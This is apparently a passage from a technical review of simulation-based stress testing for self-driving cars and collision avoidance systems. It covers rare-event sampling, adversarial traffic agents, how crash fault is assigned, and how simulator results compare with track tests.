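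Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds, rewarding runs in which only one of them failed. They searched 2,700 starting positions for each outcome. ACAS X alone failed from 10 of these and TCAS alone from 22. In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS prevented the near collision by warning both pilots earlier. ACAS X warns later partly by design, to reduce unnecessary alerts. On one set of simulated encounters, it issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the stress tests contributed to its certification case.

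### Neural networks as adversaries

The tree search treats seeds as unrelated labels, so a good result from one doesn't help it choose the next. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the tree search with reinforcement learning. In their simulation, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. At each step, a neural network receives the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the centre of a bell-shaped distribution. The simulation draws the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements from that distribution. Training adjusts the network to raise the total reward.

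The network found a more likely collision than the tree search in all three scenarios that Koren and colleagues tested. They state that it also needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but by their figures this is true in only two scenarios. In the other it needed 43%. For these comparisons, they multiplied the tree search's average step count by 100 to allow for repeated runs. A single tree search in the 43% scenario took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, while the network took 800,000 to train.

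A likely collision is not necessarily the car's fault. In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian caused the crash by walking towards the car. Only the third revealed a flaw in the driving software, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of responsibility.

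Their car used a simple mathematical model of a driver. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. During a lane change near another vehicle, the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The simple driver model crashed in 40.1% of random runs, while the commercial software did not crash in any of 2,000. With 95% confidence, the commercial software's failure rate under this noise model is below about 0.15%.

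Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to generate new examples similar to its training data. They repeatedly retrained the diffusion model on the 30% of error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were far more likely. Their log-likelihood averaged −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, and each unit is a factor of about 2.7 in likelihood.

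The reward may explain why a method designed to find likely failures found such unlikely ones. When Warner and colleagues raised the penalty for not causing a collision from 1,000 to 10,000 in preliminary tests, the share of runs with a collision rose from 72% to 96%, but the average log-likelihood fell from −2,124 to −5,360. The adversary also tended to settle on a single pattern of errors. Warner and colleagues based their noise model on the largest errors a sensor may make under an assumed requirement, not on measurements of real sensors, so even the diffusion model's collisions may be rarer on the road than they appear.

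### Why plain sampling needs 100/p runs

The most likely failure may account for little of the total risk if many other failures are possible, so a tester may also need to estimate the failure probability p.

If each run fails with probability p, N random runs produce Np failures on average, and the count varies between samples by about √(Np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(Np), so a 10% error requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten, with 10ʳ⁺² runs for a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ.

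Lee and colleagues report failure probabilities of 0.000174 for ACAS X and 0.000218 for TCAS in one set of simulated encounters. By this rule, estimating the ACAS X probability with a 10% error would take about 570,000 encounters. The set contained nearly 6 million, enough for an error of about 3% if every encounter counted equally. That is easily precise enough to tell the two systems apart, but running that many full driving simulations with rendered camera images would take much longer.

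### Importance sampling and its blind spots

In importance sampling, each failure drawn from the substitute distribution q gets the weight p(θ)/q(θ). Suppose the only failure is the altitude crossing from the earlier example, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and q produces it half the time. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If it occurs in 50 of 100 runs, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.00002/100 = 0.00001, which matches the true value.

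There may also be another failure that is just as likely in reality but that q produces only once in a million runs. In 1,000 runs it will almost certainly not appear, and the estimate will be half the true value. If it does appear once, its weight is 10, and the estimate will be about 500 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare failures of language models, calls this problem *under-coverage*. A sampler can produce many failures and still give a poor estimate. For the same reason, the 94.6% collision rate in the truck tests is weak evidence of how often the truck would crash.

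The best q is the real distribution restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this q requires knowing the failure probability, so testers have to approximate q.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds an approximation in stages. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler used the same idea to look for failures on the runway. For estimation, the method works as follows:

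1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current q, which is at first the real distribution.
2. Find the most dangerous scenarios in the batch, for example the worst 10%. If more than 10% are failures, use all the failures.
3. Weight these scenarios by p/q and fit a new q to them.
4. Repeat until q produces failures often, then draw a final sample and compute the weighted estimate.

For example, a single disturbance, such as a gust of wind, might follow a standard normal distribution and cause a failure whenever it exceeds 4. The failure probability is then about 0.000032, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs for a 10% error. In the first batch, the worst 10% of gusts exceed 1.28 and average 1.75, so the method moves the centre of q from 0 to 1.75. The next two batches move it to about 3.3 and then 4.2. More than half of the draws from q are now failures, and about 450 runs give a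 10% error. Including the three batches of 1,000 used to find q, the total is under 3,500 runs.

### A highway study

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a much harder problem. A simulated car drives along 2 kilometres of a California highway with five others. Neural networks, trained on recordings of real traffic, control the other cars. The search varies the other cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 of the networks' weights. A run counts as dangerous if the *time to collision*, the time until the cars would hit each other at their current speeds, falls below a threshold.

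They tested one driving system that relies on a laser scanner (lidar) and another that also uses a camera. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors:

| System | Threshold | Runs in each sample | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.14 s | 100,000 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.22 s | 50,000 | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |

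O'Kelly and colleagues report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. This figure leaves out the runs needed to find q. For the lidar system, finding q took 500,000 runs, in 100 batches of 5,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 5 per million, compared with 9 per million for the cross-entropy method. For the camera system, finding q took only 20,000 runs, and the method was still more precise than plain sampling when those runs were counted.

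The cross-entropy estimates for the camera system were lower than those from plain sampling at all four thresholds tested. This could be chance, since the same runs supplied all four estimates, but one would also expect it if q missed some kinds of dangerous event.

The learned distribution also helps with diagnosis. Under it, other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. Many of the dangerous events were sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the car's centre. This measure scores side contact as more dangerous than front contact, as in the Apollo pedestrian test.

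Some critics fault falsification for ignoring how likely a failure is, which they consider essential for deciding what to fix. They use simulated drivers to estimate the failure rate. If those drivers imitate real ones poorly, the search can still find dangerous scenarios, but the estimated rate may be wrong.

More recent methods are designed to find a better q with fewer runs. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate model to locate failures. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) addresses systems with several separate kinds of failure. It builds on *subset simulation*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million failure can become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification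 of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds error guarantees that hold for a limited number of runs.

### The case for a statistical foundation

Companies often test self-driving cars on a catalogue of difficult scenarios instead of a random sample of driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests cannot yet show how much risk remains or when to stop testing. Covering every scenario in a catalogue does not measure how often the car will crash.

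Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds only such faults may improve safety less than ordinary driving that exposes a few faults that cause failures more often.

They propose measuring the *probability of failure per scenario*, with scenarios drawn as often as they occur in real driving. If scenarios of type i make up a share wᵢ of driving and the car fails in a fraction fᵢ of them, the overall probability of failure is the sum of wᵢfᵢ. A company can therefore keep its catalogue if it knows the shares and corrects for the bias introduced by any search within each type, for example by importance sampling.

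Their analysis also shows when testing from a catalogue finds a fault sooner than random driving. Suppose the catalogue has ten types of scenario, the company tests them equally, and the car's only fault appears in one of them. If that type makes up 1% of driving, it comes up ten times as often in the catalogue tests as in random driving. If it makes up half of driving, it comes up five times as often in random driving.

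A simulator adds its own error. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues compare 17 near misses in 500 road tests (3.4%) with 45 in 2,000 simulations (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these results support only 83% confidence. More simulations reduce the sampling error but cannot correct a simulator that makes driving too easy. The check is also much weaker for rare failures. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, 500 road tests would almost certainly contain no failures, so a simulator that wrongly showed none would match the road tests.

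## Self-driving software against simulated traffic

Most of the searches described so far set the whole scenario before the run begins. In traffic, other drivers keep acting throughout the run, and each action is another variable to search over. Suppose one car can change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on, and chooses one of these actions at each of 40 steps. It has 5⁴⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 9 × 10²⁷, even before the tester varies where the cars start.

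A fixed sequence of actions also stays the same whatever the ego vehicle does. The alternative is a *policy*, a rule that picks each action from the current positions and speeds. In practice, finding a policy means searching over the weights of a neural network, and each extra road user may need its own network. But a tester can reuse a trained policy from new starting positions. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019), a trained attacker caught the ego vehicle in time from 68% of starting positions, against about 10% for random attackers.

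### Breeding dangerous manoeuvres

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, searched over fixed sequences. They tested Apollo, the Baidu driving software from the pedestrian example, in a simulator called LGSVL. Each of the other vehicles gets a list of manoeuvres, such as "accelerate to 20 metres per second" or "change to the left lane". A genetic algorithm improves the lists:

1. Simulate a batch of scenarios and score each by its most dangerous moment. The score is the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop under comfortable braking.
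2. Build the next batch mainly from the scenarios with the lowest scores, swapping vehicles between scenarios and changing some manoeuvres at random.
3. After a near miss, pause and search close variants of that scenario.
4. If the scores stop improving, start again with scenarios unlike any tried before.

A simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so 20 hours allowed only about 330 runs. In that time AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes, while a version of adaptive stress testing found 5 and random manoeuvres produced 1. Some crashes pointed to specific faults. In one, Apollo perceived two cars side by side as a single car in the next lane and accelerated into the one ahead of it. In another, it judged a car drifting into its lane to be stationary, when the car was moving at 4.56 metres per second.

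### Dynasto's two steps

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy with a search over starting values. The simulations place the ego vehicle and one adversary on a two-lane highway in HighwayEnv, a two-dimensional simulator. The study tested two ego controllers, both neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep right. One had trained alongside a single ordinary car and the other alongside four defensive ones.

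In the first step, the adversary learns to cause crashes. It observes the positions and velocities of both cars and chooses among the five actions listed above, for up to 40 steps. It receives a small reward whenever it is closer to the ego vehicle than a safe distance, 30 points for a *valid* crash, and a penalty for an invalid one. A crash is invalid if, at any time before it, the adversary cut in too close, braked too close in front of the ego vehicle, or accelerated behind it in the same lane.

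For two cars in the same lane, "too close" means less than

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2b} + v_f\tau + d_{\min}$$

where v_f is the speed of the car behind, v_l the speed of the car in front, b the braking of both cars (5 metres per second squared), τ the reaction time of the car behind (0.2 seconds) and d_min a margin of 5 metres. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the car in front is doing only 20, it is 32.5 metres.

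In the second step, a genetic algorithm varies 11 numbers: the position, lane, heading, speed and target lane of each car, and one number that selects a crash recorded in the first step. The simulator replays the adversary's actions from that crash with the new starting values, so only the ego vehicle still reacts during the run.

Each method had 4,000 runs, which Dynasto split into 3,000 for training the adversary and 1,000 for the second step. Humeniuk and colleagues repeated every search at least ten times and counted valid crashes after removing near-duplicates. Random actions found the fewest, followed by an adversary rewarded for every crash, a genetic algorithm that evolved fixed action sequences, and an adversary rewarded only for valid crashes. Dynasto found about 200 distinct valid crashes for each controller, 60% to 70% more than the adversary rewarded only for valid crashes.

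Part of this gain comes from searching a larger space. While the adversary trained, both cars always started at 25 metres per second and pointed straight ahead. The second step varied their speeds from 20 to 29 metres per second and turned them slightly. A version that also varied the starting values during training is a fairer comparison. Dynasto found 11.4% more crashes than this version for the first controller and about 78% more for the second. Humeniuk and colleagues suggest that improving one component at a time is more stable than changing both together.

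Many of the crashes showed simple weaknesses. The ego vehicle changed lanes into a car beside it, failed to brake for a slowing car, or merged so close in front of the adversary that the adversary rear-ended it.

### Learning to attack or sampling attacks

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared a learned attacker with VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler. The attacker drives in front of several cars that use adaptive cruise control. It succeeds if two of those cars get dangerously close to each other while it stays at a safe distance itself. Like CRLFal in the transmission benchmark, it chooses its inputs step by step, here from laser-scanner readings. The table gives averages over four repetitions of 1,000 simulations:

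| | Cross-entropy | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Single lane: counterexamples | 528 | 104 |
| Single lane: seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Several lanes: counterexamples | 118 | 155 |
| Several lanes: seconds per simulation | 2.2 | 7.2 |

With several lanes, the learned attacker found more counterexamples per simulation than cross-entropy, but its simulations took over three times as long. It therefore needed about 47 seconds per counterexample, while cross-entropy needed 19. On a single lane the gap was much larger, at 70 seconds to 7. The learned attacker is the better choice if the number of runs is limited, but in these tests cross-entropy was better if computing time was limited.

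Chang and colleagues described each counterexample by features such as which cars crashed, then measured diversity in two ways. *Dispersion* is the size of the largest gap that the counterexamples leave in the feature space, and *discrepancy* is how unevenly they are spread. Lower is better for both. On a single lane, the learned attacker scored better on both dispersion (0.903 against 0.954) and discrepancy (0.094 against 0.111), even though it had found only a fifth as many counterexamples. With several lanes, it was slightly better on dispersion but clearly worse on discrepancy (0.147 against 0.092).

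Chang and colleagues also conclude that the learned attacker's counterexamples were more realistic, meaning closer to a normal driver's behaviour. The evidence is weak because the differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions.

### Reusing part of a simulation

Two scenarios that differ only near the end have the same beginning, and simulating it twice is wasteful. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, avoid this with a method from robot motion planning. Their ego vehicle is a car whose neural network steers it along a winding track with three round obstacles, using a laser scanner. The search grows a tree in which each point is a complete scenario together with its run:

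1. Pick a scenario from the tree, usually one in which the car came close to a collision and sometimes one in a little-explored region.
2. Move one or more of its obstacles a short way.
3. Find the first moment at which the car's scanner would have detected the change.
4. Return the simulation to that moment, continue from there, and add the new scenario to the tree.

On the longest track, uniform random sampling needed 240 scenarios on average to find a failure, Bayesian optimization needed 156, and the best version of the tree search needed 110. The tree search used 35% as many simulated control steps as random sampling. Most of this saving came from choosing better scenarios, which cut the number tried by more than half. Reusing the start of each run shortened the average simulation by only about a quarter, from 91 steps to 68. A genetic algorithm needed 211 scenarios, but it worked with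 only four at a time, which may have limited its performance.

The obstacles in these tests never move. In principle the method also works for moving traffic, since a lane change 20 seconds into a run does not affect the first 20 seconds. But the simulator and the driving software would both have to return exactly to an earlier state, which is harder for a large program like Apollo than for a single neural network.

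Dynasto's 200 crashes in 4,000 runs and the tree search's single failure in 110 scenarios don't show which method is better. The two were tested with different simulators and ego vehicles, and the tree search stops at its first failure, while Dynasto continues to collect them.

### Whose fault was the crash?

A crash is not evidence of a fault in the driving software when an attacker rams the ego vehicle or when a pedestrian walks into it, as some did in Koren and colleagues' stress tests. Testers therefore need a way to separate the ego vehicle's failures from crashes that nobody could have prevented.

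The simplest tests assign fault based on the contact itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses rules based on those of nuPlan, an earlier benchmark. The ego vehicle is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it, but not if it was standing still. For side and rear contacts, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is always its fault. These rules are easy to apply, but under them the ego vehicle is at fault for hitting a car that cut in a metre ahead, and not at fault if it brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it.

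Other tests check whether the ego vehicle had room to escape. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses language models to write traffic scenarios for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It classes a crash as avoidable if, at some moment in the last 2 seconds before impact, the ego vehicle had either 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop with 1.5 metres to spare by braking at 6.5 metres per second squared. By this test, 40% of the crashes were avoidable with one setting for the ego vehicle's speed and 80% with another.

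Ghazal and colleagues chose these thresholds themselves and call the result weak evidence of a correctable fault. The 2-second window is a particular problem at high speed. Above about 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), a car driving at constant speed towards a parked lorry can no longer stop in time when the window opens, because its stopping distance is longer than the distance it travels in 2 seconds. If it also has no room to swerve, the test does not count the crash as the car's fault, even if the lorry had been visible for a kilometre.

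A third approach replaces the ego vehicle with a model of a good driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a crash against the ego vehicle only if a "careful and competent" driver, as defined in UN Regulation 157, would have avoided it. They train their attacker to produce such crashes, then use three driver models to check whether the ego vehicle was at fault. On city streets, it was at fault in 88.7%, 79.7% and 97.1% of the crashes under the respective models. It was at fault under all three in 73.8% of the crashes and under none in 2.2%.

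The share also depends on the road, and under the main driver model it fell to 57.5% at roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model that only brakes has fewer ways to avoid a car approaching along a curve. A human driver might steer away, so some of the excused crashes may be real failures.

Dynasto's rules instead assign fault based on the adversary's behaviour. If the adversary kept its distance, the crash is the ego vehicle's fault. This is strict on the ego vehicle, since a gap of 10 metres at 25 metres per second is only 0.4 seconds of travel. The rules can also discard real failures because, as written, they apply to the whole run. An adversary that accelerated behind the ego vehicle early on would invalidate an unrelated crash much later. The rules cover only two cars on a highway.

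A hypothetical crash shows how much the tests' results can differ. The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second when another car moves into its lane 12 metres ahead at the same speed and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The ego vehicle doesn't react and hits the car 2.2 seconds after the braking starts.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact rules | Ego vehicle at fault | It hit a car ahead of it |
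| Humeniuk and colleagues | Valid failure | The gap of 12 m exceeded the required 10 m |
| Ghazal and colleagues | Unavoidable, unless 5 m was free at the side | Stopping takes 49.6 m with the margin, and the clear road was at most 12 m |
| Model driver who brakes as hard as the car ahead | Depends on reaction time | The driver must start braking within 0.48 seconds |

Ghazal and colleagues' formula sets a strict standard for the adversary here because it treats the car ahead as already stationary. The 0.48 seconds in the last row shows why driver models with different reaction times can give different verdicts.

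One of the Apollo crashes raises the same issue. The car ahead hit a stationary vehicle and stopped almost instantly. Apollo began braking 7.3 metres away at 41 kilometres per hour, but it needed at least 8.75 metres to stop. Li and colleagues still class this crash as avoidable and suggest steering into the next lane if it is free, which a model driver that can only brake could not have done.

### A hundred versions of one crash

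Li and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer for another 180 hours after the first 20. It found 46 more crashes, all variants of the five types it had already found. Fixing the cause of one crash usually prevents its variants too, so these 46 added little information about what to fix.

Li and colleagues took the lack of new types as a sign that the search was saturated. A later comparison suggests that other types may have remained. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, ran several searches on a newer version of Apollo, with 1,600 simulations each, and averaged the results over three repetitions:

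| Search | Crashes | Types of crash |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT, which changes manoeuvres in preset combinations | 266 | 9 |
| Chen and colleagues' search | 310 | 11 |
| The same search without its first stage | 197 | 7 |

AV-Fuzzer found almost as many crashes as the best search but fewer than half as many types of crash. Chen and colleagues explain that it keeps breeding new scenarios from those closest to a crash, which tend to resemble each other. Their own search first looks for scenarios with many *conflicts*, in which two vehicles reach the same place within 3 seconds of each other. It then adjusts the vehicles' speeds to turn conflicts into crashes. A scenario can contain several conflicts, and each may lead to a different crash.

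Counting types requires a decision about what makes two crashes the same. Li and colleagues grouped crashes by hand according to their likely causes in the software, while Chen and colleagues grouped them by the vehicles' paths and actions. Humeniuk and colleagues automated the grouping. They turn each run into a list of codes, one per time step, such as 6 when the adversary cuts in, 7 when it brakes in the ego vehicle's lane, 999 for the crash and 0 when nothing notable happens. A crash after a cut-in and two steps of braking might be

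```
0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999
```

The distance between two runs is the number of codes one must insert, delete or replace to turn one run's list into the other's. An algorithm links each run to its nearest neighbours and splits the resulting network into clusters. This grouped the roughly 200 crashes for each controller into about 12 clusters. Dynasto found about 20% more clusters than the version that varied starting values during training. Replacing the genetic algorithm in Dynasto's second step with random sampling did not change the number of clusters by a statistically significant amount.

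A weakness of the distance is that it also counts uneventful time steps. If the same crash happens three steps later, the list gains three zeros, so the distance is 3. Removing the cut-in from the example replaces one code, so the distance is only 1, even though the crash may have a different cause.

Ghazal and colleagues measure how diverse the traffic is rather than how diverse the crashes are. For each step of a scenario, they list every other vehicle's intended position, as one of eight zones around the ego vehicle, and its speed, in 10 mph bands. The *Jaccard distance* between two scenarios is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct entries that appear in both lists. If each list has 10 entries and they share 4, there are 16 distinct entries and the distance is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Two scenarios can be far apart by this measure and still expose the same fault in the ego vehicle.

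Cluster counts from different studies are therefore not comparable. Ghazal and colleagues report about 404 unique clusters per run of their method, which tries at most 450 scenarios, so their grouping combines very few scenarios. Dynasto's grouping puts about 17 crashes in each cluster.

### Comparing methods on common ground

The same tool can give very different results in two studies. AV-Fuzzer's 59 crashes in 200 hours correspond to a crash in about 2% of runs, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it caused a crash in 19% of runs. The second study used a newer simulator and a different road, and deliberately placed the other vehicles where they were likely to interfere with the ego vehicle, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Apollo got worse.

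The number of simulation runs may also determine which method works better. Li and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm beat reinforcement learning, while in the Dynasto tests the adversary rewarded for valid crashes beat a genetic algorithm. Reinforcement learning needs many runs before it improves, and Li and colleagues could run only a few hundred in their main comparison. In their simulator, Dynasto's 4,000 runs would have taken ten days.

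Published rankings of testing methods do not always replicate. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated a study of MORLOT, a reinforcement learning method that searches for several kinds of violation at once, and could not confirm that it beat random testing. A deep reinforcement learning agent with a single goal did beat random testing.

Repeating older experiments is harder now because LGSVL, the simulator behind AV-Fuzzer, is no longer maintained. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) provides a common platform built on CARLA, with 12 driving systems and five testing methods. All of them use one scenario format, which lists the route and start time of every vehicle and pedestrian, along with obstacles, weather and traffic-light timings. A tester can therefore change the driving system or the testing method and keep everything else the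 same.

Drivora also runs several simulations at once, and Cheng and colleagues found that the number of completed scenarios grew almost in proportion to the number of simulators. Drivora can put the same driving software in several cars, which revealed a deadlock between three of them that no test with a single ego vehicle could have found. In another demonstration, a driving system built on a vision-language model mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and remained stationary.

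Cheng and colleagues have so far published demonstrations. They leave a systematic comparison of the methods to future work, along with adding reinforcement learning to the search. The current format has other vehicles follow routes set in advance, so it would need an extension to support an adversary that responds to the ego vehicle, like the one in Dynasto's first step. Testers would still have to agree on parameter ranges, how to determine fault and what counts as a distinct crash. Results from a single simulator may also depend on its errors, since two simulators can produce different outcomes for the same scenario.

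## Simulated pedestrian crossings repeated on a test track

A counterexample from a simulator is most useful if the real system would fail in the same scenario. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead testers. A *false alarm* is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality. *False confidence* arises when the real system fails in ways the simulator does not reproduce. To measure either, testers have to run the same scenarios on a real vehicle, as Fremont and colleagues did with Apollo and the hesitating pedestrian.

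### Seven scenarios on the track

In 2% of the simulated scenarios, Apollo violated its specification by coming within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The simulated streets were built from laser scans and photographs of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The testers then ran Apollo on a Lincoln MKZ at the real site, using a dummy pedestrian on a platform pulled by a motor.

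Track testing is slow, so the testers could try only a few scenarios. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs. The testers plotted ρ against the parameters and picked seven scenarios: two failures from the main cluster, three passes close to failures, and two passes surrounded by other passes. They left out the failures at long start delays, which their equipment could not easily reproduce.

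| Scenario | ρ in simulation (m) | ρ on the track, lowest to highest (m) | Track runs that violated the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | −0.27 | −0.44 to 3.69 | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | −0.59 | −0.92 to 0.74 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 1.55 | 4.70 to 5.39 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 2.28 | 0.90 to 11.88 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 3.35 | −0.56 to 3.86 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 2.95 | 0.29 to 6.00 | 0 of 3 |
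| Safe 2 | 3.45 | 3.86 to 6.50 | 0 of 2 |

The scenarios that failed in simulation also failed in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and in one of these the car hit the dummy. The scenarios that passed in simulation also passed in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3%).

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 8 is wide, about 24% to 91%, and the eight runs cover only two scenarios. Still, if the simulated results were unrelated to the track results, a split as uneven as 5 of 8 against 1 of 15 would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. The simulated margin was less informative, since the only scenario that passed in simulation but failed on the track had the second-widest margin of the seven.

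### Why the simulation and the track differed

Part of the difference came from the test equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so an operator started a countdown when the car began to move and released the dummy by hand. To separate these errors from the simulator's, Fremont and colleagues took the actual parameter values from four track runs and simulated each run five times.

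The car's paths were compared using the *Skorokhod distance*, which measures the worst mismatch between two runs in position or timing. A run that is 1 metre off at a single point, or 1 second late throughout, has a distance of 1 from the original. The distance averaged 5.1 to 10.9 between the real run and its simulations, and 1.1 to 3.7 among the five simulations. If the distance between real and simulated runs were small enough, a tester could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road, but here it was larger than the widest simulated margin in the table (3.45 metres).

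The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Other possible causes include sparser data from the simulated laser scanner, errors in the car's GPS position and differences between the computers that ran Apollo. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation among the five simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

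The testers also replayed Apollo's logs from the six track runs that violated the specification. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs, it switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the sixth, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Two runs of the same scenario failed for different reasons, one because of detection and the other because of planning. A simulated failure can therefore recur on the track for a different reason. Fremont and colleagues give causes only for the track runs.

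A later experiment separated the effects of sensing and motion. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested a small robot car in four ways: entirely in simulation, as a real car with simulated sensor data, as a real car with virtual obstacles inserted into its real sensor data, and entirely in reality. Differences in sensing changed the car's behaviour more than differences in motion did. The tests with virtual obstacles in real sensor data came closest to the fully real ones.

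### Searching in two simulators at once

Most testers have no track, but they can check whether a failure also occurs in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) builds this check into the search for failures. Its method, MultiSim, looks for roads on which a neural network fails to keep a car in its lane. Each road has five segments, each defined by an angle and a length. A run fails if the car gets more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane.

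MultiSim works as follows:

1. Generate 20 random roads.
2. Run the car on each road in two simulators. Record how far it strayed in each, how much the two results differ, and how different the road is from earlier ones.
3. Rank the roads. One road beats another if it is at least as good on all of these measures and better on at least one. Large deviations, close agreement between simulators and unfamiliar roads all count as good.
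4. Breed new roads by swapping the ends of good ones and changing individual segments. Replace some of the poorly ranked roads with random ones, and return to step 2.
5. When time runs out, report only the roads on which the car failed in both simulators.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco tested three neural networks with each pair of the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They then ran a sample of the reported failures five times in the remaining simulator and called a failure *valid* if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches two simulators separately and merges the results, and 47% for searching a single simulator.

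The last comparison is not quite fair, because a failure from a single simulator had to recur in both of the others, while a failure from MultiSim had to recur in only one. If each of the other simulators independently reproduced 69% of the single-simulator failures, about 47% would recur in both. The stricter check could therefore explain nearly all of the gap, though it would explain less if the two simulators tended to reproduce the same failures. MultiSim beat the earlier two-simulator method, which faced the same check, by only 5 percentage points.

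The choice of simulators mattered more. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one network but only about 25% for another. For the second network, the share rose to 80% with BeamNG and Udacity.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco also trained a classifier to predict which roads the two simulators would disagree on, so that MultiSim could skip them. With BeamNG and Donkey, this raised the share of valid failures from 26% to 44% for the weakest network, but lowered it to 93% for the network already near 99%.

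### Failures that only one simulator can show

Simulators can agree with each other and still be wrong about reality, because they may share an error. A failure that appears in only one simulator may also be real if the others leave out its cause. For example, a simulator that gives the driving software the pedestrian's true position could never reproduce the missed detection that led to Apollo's collision on the track.

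Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, measured how much a simple simulator can miss. They paired detailed simulators with faster ones that supply perfect perception or simplify the physics. The detailed and simple simulators' pass/fail results matched on 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of the matching results were passes, so these figures overstate how well the simulators match on failures. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both.

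SimFusion, their search method, uses a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree. It runs a scenario in the simple simulator if they probably will and in the detailed one otherwise. The table compares it with searches that used only one simulator for the same length of time. The figures are averages over six searches, and a failure counts only if it occurs in the detailed simulator:

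| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 failures in 663 runs | 76 in 360 | 247 in 410 |
| Car cutting in (Autoware Mini) | 0 in 613 | 129 in 320 | 177 in 305 |
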